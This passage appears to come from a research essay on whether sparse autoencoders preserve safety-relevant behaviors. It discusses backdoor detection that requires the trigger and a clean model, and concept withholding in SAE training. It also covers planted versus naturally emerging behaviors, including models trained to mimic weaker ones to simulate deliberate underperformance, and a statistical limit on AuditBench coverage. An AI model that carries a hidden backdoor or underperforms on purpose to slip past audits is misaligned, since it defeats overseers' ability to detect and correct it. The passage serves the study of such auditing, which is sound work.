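Other planted tests give the tester information that a real auditor would lack. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes a method for finding backdoors, hidden behaviors that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The method compares latents in a clean model and a backdoored copy on prompts containing the trigger, so the tester needs both the trigger and the clean model.

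Researchers can also withhold a concept from an SAE's training data instead of planting a behavior in the model. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) removed all pictures of one kind of fish from an SAE's training images and later looked for latents that could detect it. The results suggest that SAEs can sometimes detect a concept they never saw in training. But the paper used pictures of the fish to choose the latents, so this was also a search for a known concept.

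Planted behaviors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, while a behavior that emerges naturally could be more diffuse. In other cases, planted behaviors can be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to imitate weaker ones, so these models may have no internal concept of deliberate underperformance that an SAE could preserve.

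Researchers can plant only behaviors they have thought of, and they can test only a few. If an SAE preserved all 14 behaviors in AuditBench, and these were a random sample of the dangers that matter, it could still lose up to 19% of those dangers, at 95% confidence. The behaviors are not a random sample, so the true limit could be higher.
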